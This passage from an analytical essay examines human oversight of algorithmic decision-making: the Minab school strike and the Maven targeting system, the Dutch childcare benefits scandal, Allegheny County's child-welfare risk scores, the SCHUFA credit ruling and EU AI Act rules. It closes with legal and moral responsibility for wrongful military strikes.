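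But even a large backlog might have been manageable. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a current satellite picture with an old one and search for the site online, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. The 15 minutes is a guess, and harder cases would take longer. Still, the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and a strike on a building that had been there for years could have waited until someone checked it.

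Missiles struck the school at about 10:45 in the morning, roughly an hour into the war, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Staff had therefore probably finished reviewing it as a target before the first strikes. The pressure came from the number of targets that had to be ready for the opening day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Bloomberg reported that an order for an extensive assault came in the final days of February, and that staff used Maven to do in minutes work that had once taken hours.

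Under American doctrine, vetting the intelligence behind a target is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this check on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether anyone requested this vetting. Specialists can also compare satellite images in detail. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, without such a comparison, reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

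### The missing civilian-harm staff

Some of the people whose job was to look for civilians had gone. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for reducing civilian harm that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis before attacks. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

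The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up in 2023 to support this work, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) takes these numbers from an unreleased Pentagon report and cites two defence officials who said that staffing was unchanged in July 2026. At Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, the civilian-harm team went from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

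Bloomberg found that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the Minab site before the strike. One person could hardly have reviewed every target, since 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day would leave 36 seconds for each. Ten people dividing the targets among them could have spent six minutes on each, which might have been enough to notice a playground in a current picture.

The old team might not have saved the school. It might have reviewed only targets that already seemed doubtful, and the school was listed as part of a naval base. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year, but they were judging many operations together.

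The cuts also affected the investigation of the strike. Officials told Turse that the center's remaining staff weren't allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon opened a separate investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. But CNN found that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence itself.

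### A check that nobody owned

Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Palantir's Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't flag the school. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Palantir's position is reasonable if its contract never included this job. A company that builds a display for military intelligence can't send its own analysts to check every building in Iran. But if the staff believed that the software would catch old data, they had less reason to look for it themselves, even though the company was relying on them to do it.

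An auditor could have found this gap before the war. She could have asked the staff, "Who checks whether a target's information is current?" and then asked the supplier whether its software did. She could also have run a test with seeded errors, giving Maven a few outdated files on places that had since changed and watching whether the software flagged them or its users caught them.

Unnamed officials described the staff's expectations to one news organisation. Their account doesn't establish how many people shared those expectations or whether the officer who approved the school as a target did. It does show how automation bias can arise even when software produces no output, because some of the staff may have taken the lack of an alert as evidence that the file was sound.

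### AI, the old database or haste

Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Other officials have rejected the emphasis on AI. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and Science Friday noted soon after the strike that American officials had told The New York Times AI was probably not to blame.

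These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Software that draws on the official database could easily recommend a school if the database lists it as a naval building. The recommendation would then be wrong because people hadn't corrected the record, even if the software worked as designed.

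The case against AI is stronger if Maven changed which places were on the list or how carefully people checked them. Without software like Maven, Central Command would probably have had to attack fewer targets on the first day or prepare for longer. But this building was next to a naval base and had been in the records for years, so it might well have been on a shorter list too.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that AI could have made existing failures worse even if it didn't create the faulty intelligence, because it changes the conditions under which people make judgements. That is plausible, but it would be more convincing with evidence of how long staff spent on this target and what Maven showed them.

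The military considered the school a target at all because its database was out of date. This is the best-supported part of the story, because several news organisations reported within two weeks of the strike that Central Command had built the coordinates from outdated DIA data. The error might not have misled a process that relied on more than the official record. The 2019 analyst had spotted the change, the school's website was public, and commanders had been warned that their information was old.

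Haste and staffing may explain why nobody caught the error in February 2026, but they don't explain why the military failed to correct the entry in earlier years. The entry had been wrong since at least 2019, when no attack was imminent, and the civilian-harm center had 40 people at the start of 2025.

On the available evidence, the school was on the list because of the old record, and it probably stayed there because of the decision not to recheck old intelligence. The second claim relies on CNN's unnamed sources, so the full report could overturn it. AI's contribution is harder to judge. It probably helped staff prepare a long list quickly and may have falsely reassured them, but nobody has shown that the school would have been safe without it.

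Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that copies the military's existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. In Minab, the assumption was that a building listed as military was still military.

### What a human decision settles

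At a conference in October 2026, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike. Amnesty International USA reported that Anthropic's chief executive had also said that humans made the final targeting decisions, and criticised him for shifting the blame to the military. The chief executive also said he didn't know whether or how the military had used his company's software to select targets in Iran. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven during the opening strikes.

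Petraeus is probably right. Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently, and no published account suggests that a machine launched the missiles by itself. If a person approved the attack, there was a human in the loop, and investigators can ask that person what happened.

But the approval shows very little about the review. The person who approved the target may have known that the intelligence was old, or someone else may have dismissed the warning before the file arrived. Whether a person verified the target matters more than whether a person approved it. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it.

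The answer is clearer under the tracking condition of meaningful human control. Children were studying in the building, which should have decided the matter but made no difference to whether the missiles were launched. The review therefore failed that condition, no matter who made the final decision.

To find out why, an investigator would need the target file as it stood that morning, including the dates of its images. She would also need the log of warnings with the names of those who dismissed them, Maven's output for the site, and a record of who reviewed the file and for how long. These records could settle most of the dispute about AI if the Pentagon's report contains them, and it would also be a finding if the military never kept them.

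### Using AI to recheck the intelligence

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says the software can now reassess the intelligence on a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more open-source information, and Central Command has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Palantir says the new functions can flag inaccuracies "that human review missed".

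These changes address part of the failure. An automated search of public sources might have found the school's website and the painted playground. It could also save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 listed targets are wrong, and the software flags nine of them along with 5 per cent of the correct ones. Analysts would then have about 59 files to investigate instead of 1,000, which at half an hour each would take about 30 hours instead of 500.

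The software would not flag the tenth wrong target, and analysts might trust that target more than before because the software had checked it. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. Before relying on the new check, Central Command would need to know how many outdated targets it misses.

The changes do less to stop commanders from ignoring warnings. CNN reported that the platform already had alerts in February and that commanders bypassed them to save time. They could bypass a better alert too. It would help if an unresolved flag blocked the strike until a named officer had examined the evidence and recorded a reason for going ahead. The stronger refresh procedures may require something like this, but the published descriptions aren't detailed enough to tell.

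Maven also can't correct the official database by itself. This limit is sensible because software that could rewrite intelligence records might introduce errors that nobody noticed. But if an analyst discovers another converted school, somebody has to update the official entry. Otherwise her discovery, like the correct note from 2019, could be invisible to the next person who uses the database.

As of July, the people had not returned either. The civilian-protection center, with a staff of nine, was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. An assistant could help the staff read more files, but someone still has to decide which deaths to investigate and whether to believe the military's first account.

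Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Central Command could test its new system with deliberately planted errors, such as old records of places that later became schools, clinics or homes. Past cases of civilian harm would be a good source for that test, but the civilian-protection center has scrapped its database of them.

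## Reviewing machine flags in welfare, child protection and credit

When a welfare office wrongly accuses a family of fraud, the family can send in receipts, appeal to a court or talk to a reporter, and auditors can later count how many accusations were wrong. The analyst with the courier phone has none of this help. But a right to object doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects the mistake, and in the Netherlands officials went on accusing innocent parents for years.

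### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities pay parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. They used a learning system called the risk classification model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model scored each application for the risk that it was inaccurate. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand.

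Officials examined the flagged files, but they knew only that the applications were supposed to be suspicious, not why they had scored so high. One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Citizenship has no bearing on whether a mother entered her childcare hours correctly, and an official who knew that it had raised her score could have discounted it.

Even when a flagged file contained an error, this didn't show that the parent had lied. People make mistakes on long forms, so an official who searches a flagged file for errors will often find one, which may then seem to confirm the suspicion.

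Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, mostly from low-income families and disproportionately from ethnic minorities, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The authorities stopped childcare benefit payments and demanded money back. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

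The way officials applied the rules was also a cause, because a parent who couldn't document a small part of her costs might have to repay the benefit for the whole year. Explaining the scores could have protected parents whose files were in order, but not a parent who had made one real mistake. An appeal was little use to her either, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading of the rules until October 2019.

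The compensation scheme has also produced errors. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Each received €30,000 or more, which comes to at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and help for the real victims took longer as a result. The number of people compensated therefore can't be used to count the tax authorities' mistakes, let alone the model's.

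In principle the state can undo a wrong decision about money, but this has been very slow. In September 2026, more than five years after the government fell, a foundation that handles claims for extra compensation was completing about 300 a month. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that the foundation needed to complete at least 675 a month to make everyone entitled to extra compensation an offer by the end of 2027. In a judgment published in November, a court in The Hague also held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Three members of parliament questioned the government about the judgment in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

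### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Reviewers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did considerably better. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to the family. Since August 2016, call workers have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. Two models use public records to estimate how likely the authorities are to later remove a child from home and how likely someone is to call about the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

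The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so workers had seen some wrong scores, though most were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. The fault let them study errors that researchers could not ethically have introduced on purpose in cases involving real children. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, those linked to open investigations and those without a score, which left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

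| Reports, by what the worker saw | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, all others | about 30% |

The workers screened in the underrated reports about twice as often as others with displayed scores in the same range. If they had simply followed the screen, the two rates would have been the same. The social workers' visits led the county to offer services in more than half of the underrated cases but in only 15 per cent of the others, which supported the screening decisions.

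The workers did take the tool into account. They screened in about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the county introduced it, but their choices changed. They screened in 71 per cent of reports whose correct score would have made them "mandatory", up from 58 per cent before.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors attribute the workers' success partly to the information they had. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's correct history even when the software had counted it as zero. The county had also trained them to make these decisions before the score existed. Workers hired later might not have the same skill, and the study can't test this.

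The software showed no reasons for its scores, just as in the Dutch case. The call workers could manage without reasons because they had the evidence itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the model's inputs might have revealed the fault, but might also have led workers not to check the original records.

The workers were much better at noticing risk that the score had missed than at dismissing risk that it had exaggerated, which is less encouraging for targeting. Except among the highest scores, they screened in overrated reports nearly as often as correctly rated ones. They still sent a social worker to 57 per cent of the families that the software had wrongly labelled "mandatory". Many of those families may have had fairly high correct scores, so some of the visits were probably justified. But an overrated family is the counterpart of the cloth merchant, who is killed if reviewers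 fail to dismiss exaggerated risk.

In this study, a score was also "wrong" only in the narrow sense that it differed from what the same model would have produced with the right inputs. The workers corrected a data fault, so the results don't show whether they would have noticed if the model itself had learned a bad pattern.

### When a credit score is the decision

A bank clerk may have much less information to work with. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender turned down a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors or their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that the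 lenders made the actual decisions.

That last point mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If the only decision was the bank's, and a person at the bank made it, SCHUFA's scoring would fall outside the article.

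In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this view, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer whose score was too low.

The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If the bank alone counted as having made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at it. OQ could then have asked both without ever learning why she had been turned down.

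The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. It must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Human review might therefore not happen until after the decision, when somebody asks for it.

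A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign every refusal. The court didn't specify how much reliance counts as strong, but an auditor could count how many low-scoring applicants got a loan anyway. If almost none did, she could read the files to see whether the clerks had considered anything besides the score. The GDPR doesn't govern the courier unit's attacks, but the same reasoning applies. If the unit's analysts approve nearly every flag, the officer who set the threshold has in effect decided whom to attack.

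### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 mainly gives rights to the person affected, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the reviewer. Companies that supply a "high-risk" system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, which they must be able to "remain aware" of, particularly where software only makes recommendations. This requirement is stronger than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which appears to exempt separate software of that kind.

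Reviewers can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. A bank could train its clerks on this bias every year and never test whether they catch wrong scores. Article 14 sets no minimum review time per case and no limit on the share of errors reviewers may miss.

It also doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027. These include systems for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review, and for access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

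A system already in use by that date is exempt until somebody significantly changes its design, so a bank that leaves its scoring software alone may never have to comply. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their systems haven't changed. For a Dutch benefits office with an old model, the deadline to meet Article 14 falls more than nine years after the scandal brought down the government.

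The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore doesn't cover an army's courier detector, even if the army bought it from a company that must follow Article 14 when selling a similar product to a welfare office.

### What effective oversight takes

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published more practical advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance isn't a legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*:

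- The system gives the reviewer a means to intervene and override it.
- The reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate its output.
- The reviewer has agency, meaning real freedom to override the system when that is appropriate.
- The reviewer has "fitting intentions", such as wanting the decisions to be fair.

The Dutch officials lacked some of the information in the second condition. The EDPS gives employers much of the responsibility for the fourth, which is easy to overlook because it sounds like a matter of character. Its example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent them debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without reviewing them properly because their targets rewarded volume.

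The EDPS also recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time, show them examples of the system's failures during training, and have outside auditors measure how much reviewers rely on it. One such audit found that Spanish police had followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95 per cent of cases. Like any override rate, this figure doesn't show whether the officers were right to follow it. But where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it made the decisions by itself. The CJEU reasoned similarly about SCHUFA, although under the EDPS's approach organisations would have to recognise this reliance themselves, without waiting for a court.

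A 2025 study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, shows why a reviewer's intentions matter. The EDPS summarises the study's field experiments, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with or without an AI system's recommendations. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

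This doesn't contradict the Allegheny study, because the errors were of different kinds. A call worker could open a family's record and see that the software had missed something. A loan officer who reads one application usually can't see that the software turns down women more often than similar men, because that pattern appears only across hundreds of decisions. The Dutch official had the same difficulty with citizenship. An agency that wants to find discrimination therefore has to analyse the decisions together, even if every reviewer is careful and has plenty of time.

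### What carries over to targeting

In *Predicting Enemies* (2018), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, predicted that armies would borrow the kind of algorithms that American courts use in deciding whom to release on bail and police use in deciding where to patrol. In a war between states, soldiers can usually recognise the enemy. Against al-Qaeda or Islamic State, an army has to work out who belongs to the group and what they intend, which is more like police work.

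However, an army faces fewer legal constraints than a court or police force, and much less outside scrutiny. Deeks warned of a "double black box", in which outsiders can hardly oversee the operation and the algorithm's predictions are hard to explain. She argued that the military should be as open as possible about the legal basis, uses and shortcomings of its algorithms, partly because openness would improve its own decisions.

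Some safeguards for benefit claimants and borrowers can't work in an attack. A welfare office can tell a parent that it is reviewing her claim, but an army can't tell a suspected courier that it is thinking of killing him, because he would hide or warn his commanders. The army can still publish the general rules for using such software, as Deeks recommends, and tell his family afterwards what happened.

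Giving reasons transfers better to military targeting, although the reasons have to go to different people. OQ wanted the reasons for her score so that she could challenge it. The military can't give the courier reasons before the attack, but it can give them to the analyst and the lawyer, and to anyone who investigates later. Secrecy doesn't justify withholding them from people with the right clearance. The Dutch officials needed the reasons for a score as much as the parents did.

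A man flagged for attack cannot appeal beforehand. An army can ask an officer to argue his case, but this is a weak substitute. A parent who appeals knows where her receipts are, but the officer may not know that the merchant visits Lahore every month to see his mother.

Detention is different because a prisoner can answer questions. Deeks reports that American forces held at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq, and that international law requires states to review periodically whether to release certain detainees. An army that uses a risk score to decide whether to keep a prisoner could give him notice, the main reasons and a hearing. Some of the evidence might have to stay secret, but he could still explain, for example, why he travels.

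Armies could also publish their error rates. Knowing that most of a detector's flags are wrong would do little to help an armed group avoid it. Measuring the error rates would be harder than publishing them. A benefits office can ask for documents, and Allegheny County sends a social worker to the house, but an attack may destroy the evidence of who the target was. An army would learn more from flags that led to surveillance or arrest. Civilian agencies aren't always open about such figures either. Computer Weekly quotes the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which accuses Britain's benefits department of withholding "key information" about algorithmic tools that the department's own assessments had found to be biased.

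The greatest difference is that nobody can reverse a killing. Dutch families have waited years for compensation that won't repair everything, but most of them are alive to receive it. Civilian agencies can let some mistakes through the first review because an appeal may catch them later. An army that attacks has to catch every mistake beforehand, which even the Allegheny workers didn't manage. It can sometimes choose an action that it can undo instead. It might watch the phone for another month or, where soldiers can reach the owner safely, arrest and question him, then release him if he turns out to sell cloth.

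## Deciding who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose nobody catches the mistake, and the missile kills the cloth merchant. His brother asks the army who is responsible. The analyst signed the approval, but she had two minutes to decide and only a score and a summary to go on. The engineer who built the detector thought he was supplying leads for surveillance. The commander who set the threshold believed an analyst properly checked every flag. All three contributed to the merchant's death, but each can name somebody else who should have prevented it.

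### The responsibility gap

People normally deserve blame only for what they could control and could have foreseen. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody meets these conditions for what a learning machine does. The machine changes its behaviour as it learns, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, and blaming either would be unfair. He called this a responsibility gap.

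Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, its commander didn't choose to bomb the soldiers, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow thought that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

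Decision support differs from Sparrow's aircraft because a person approves each attack. Approval gives that person the control that blame requires, but blame also requires knowledge. If the analyst had no way of learning that the man sold cloth, she lacked that knowledge.

A commander who has seen the detector's error rate can foresee that most of the people it flags will not be couriers, even though nobody could foresee that it would pick out this merchant. We blame a drunk driver for driving, although he can't foresee whom he will hit. Ignorance doesn't excuse a commander who never had the error rate measured, because he chose to use the detector without knowing it.

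Some deaths may still be nobody's fault. An analyst might spend a day on a case, check three independent sources and be deceived by all of them. Armies made mistakes like that long before they had computers. Even in such cases, the army owes the victim's family an explanation and probably compensation, which it can provide without blaming anyone.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which blame falls on a person who had little control. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

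One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was closed, and much of the early blame fell on them.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had reportedly been watching a video on her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had decided to use one safety driver per car instead of two, and relied on her to stay alert alone even though she rarely had to intervene.

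The analyst with 80 flags to review in a shift is in a similar position. The software logs her name beside each approval, but there may be no written record of the decision to give her 80 flags. She also doesn't understand the detector well enough to meet the tracing condition, so it would be unfair to make her alone answer for its errors.

Past American strikes offer limited support for Elish's worry, because blame has seldom fallen heavily on anyone. The more common danger in targeting seems to be that nobody answers for a wrong decision. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, finds that the Pentagon disciplined people in only a few cases. After an American aircraft repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the law of war but imposed minimal discipline.

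### Answering for the arrangement

The best reply to both worries is that people designed the review. The commander chose the threshold and the staffing, the procurement officers accepted software without asking how often it was wrong, and the designers decided what the screen would show. All of them had time to think, and most had the authority to change something. It is fair to ask them why an analyst had two minutes to approve a killing, even if none of them had heard of the merchant.

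This reply can spread blame so widely that it means little. The officers could blame the legislators who funded the software, and the legislators could blame the voters. A reasonable limit is to hold responsible only those who had the power to change the review and reason to know that it worked badly. That would include a commander who read the test results, but not every legislator who voted for the budget.

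Approving a bad review process is also a different wrong from knowingly killing an innocent man. The merchant's brother may feel that reprimanding an officer for poor staffing doesn't address the killing, and he would be partly right. The reply also doesn't excuse an analyst who knew most flags were wrong and approved them anyway when he could have refused.

### What the attacker knew

Lawyers ask narrower questions than philosophers do. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) separates three legal questions that public debate often mixes up: whether an attack broke the law of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally responsible.

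An army breaks the law of war if it directs an attack at a civilian, even by mistake, though the United States considers the attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind, which generally means intent and knowledge under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. An analyst who sincerely believes that the merchant is a courier lacks that intent and knowledge, however careless she was. A nominal review therefore protects her, because she sees less information that a prosecutor could use to prove what she knew.

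Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustifiable risk, can count as acting "willfully". Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, cites the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in the 2003 Galić case that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". The jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a person who shells a town at high and unjustifiable risk to civilians without wanting to kill them. But the US military generally understands "willfully" to mean deliberately, which would exclude recklessness.

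If recklessness is enough to convict, a nominal review can strengthen the case against the analyst. An analyst who has been told that 16 of 17 flags are wrong, and who approves one after a glance at the score, knows the risk she is taking. If her superiors told her only the low false alarm rate, she may honestly believe the flag is correct. A prosecutor would therefore need her training materials and a copy of her screen. An army could protect its analysts from prosecution by hiding the error rate from them, but the officer who decided to hide it might then be reckless.

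American military law has a charge that is easier to prove, dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Orenstein explains that a prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused intended to hit a civilian.

Under Article 92, whether the analyst is at fault for a nominal review depends on how the army wrote her duties. She fully performed them if she was told to confirm the phone number and the location, but two minutes with a score would hardly count if she was told to verify that the man was a courier. Article 92 also applies only to uniformed service members, not to a civilian analyst, a contractor or a defence secretary.

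### What the commander should have known

Commanders can be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. This rule works badly when review is nominal, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the analyst didn't know enough to be guilty, the commander can't be liable under this rule for her actions.

If a commander approved the attack himself, or ordered analysts to accept flags without checking them, a prosecutor can charge him over his own decision without proving that the analyst was guilty. The prosecutor would still have to prove the commander's state of mind, which raises the same dispute about recklessness.

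According to Orenstein, a commander is liable only if he knew about a subordinate's crime or consciously disregarded clear signs of it. The Rome Statute applies the conscious disregard standard to civilian superiors. Under the Statute, a military commander is liable if he knew or "should have known" that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and "should have known" is easier to prove than conscious disregard.

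The evidence would be whatever the commander had received: complaints from analysts, reports of wrongful deaths, approval rates and the results of seeded-error tests. If a test showed that analysts missed 70 per cent of the wrong flags when they had two minutes, and the commander kept that limit, he could hardly argue afterwards that he had trusted the review. A commander who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason not to order the test, so an army should require it.

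### The duty to take precautions

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target does not depend on anyone's criminal intent. Orenstein treats a failure to verify as a separate breach from hitting the wrong target. Kumar adds that such a failure is not automatically a war crime.

A nominal review weakens the army's legal case most on whether it verified its targets. Approving a target without being able to assess it isn't verification, so evidence that analysts had 20 seconds per target helps to prove a breach. An investigator would need to establish what else the army could have checked, how long that would have taken and whether the attack could have waited. The army could answer that it had no way to get the information or that a delay would have led to deaths.

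What is feasible also depends on rank. The analyst may not be able to order new satellite pictures or postpone an attack, but a general can. Kumar quotes commentators who conclude that the duty to gather information can therefore extend to the highest levels of command.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that an army that uses a decision support system to choose targets must also take precautions to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable. On that view, an army that never measured its courier detector's precision had failed in its duty before the detector produced its first flag. The American Law of War Manual is less strict, since it does not treat poor military judgement alone as a breach of the duty to take precautions.

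### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so the merchant's brother needn't work out which officer was at fault. He would have to show that the army killed the merchant and that the attack broke the law of war. The army can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software or the analyst, because it used the software and the analyst worked for it. Kumar explains that a state that violates the law of war must make full reparation, which includes compensation and rehabilitation.

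Finding a court is difficult. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have both consented in some form, and a state's own courts often refuse to judge its military operations. The brother is in a much weaker position than a Dutch parent, who can sue the government at home.

States sometimes pay for a wrong decision even when no one has been convicted. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, although no court had convicted anyone in the ship's crew. More often, according to Kumar, the United States makes *ex gratia* payments, which don't admit wrongdoing and don't aim to meet the international standard for compensation.

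### The supplier

A supplier might be liable if it knowingly sold unsuitable software or concealed test results. The evidence would be the contract, the specifications, the error rates the supplier measured and what it told the army. But American law strongly protects military suppliers.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter crash, the US Supreme Court limited claims over the design of military equipment. The supplier has a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

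Relatives of the *Vincennes* victims faced another obstacle when they sued companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom authorised military force is directed. Relatives of a man whom software wrongly flagged would probably get the same answer.

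After a nominal review, the supplier can also argue that an officer checked the flag and made the decision. This argument is weaker if the supplier designed the screen for 20-second approvals or advertised how little time its customers needed. Even where nobody can sue the supplier, its files can help show what the army knew. The written warning that protects the company under *Boyle* also proves that someone in the government was warned.

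### The legal findings on Minab

Lawyers have applied these rules to the Minab school strike. They mostly agree that the strike probably broke the law of war but disagree about whether it was a war crime.

In March 2026, Orenstein found it hard to reconcile the use of outdated intelligence with the duty to do everything feasible, since unclassified satellite pictures showed the school. But he thought a war-crimes prosecution under the Rome Statute would probably fail, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known the building was a school. He considered dereliction of duty the most realistic charge.

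In April, more than 100 international law experts in the United States went further. In a joint statement that Kumar cites, they wrote that the strike likely violated the law and could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless.

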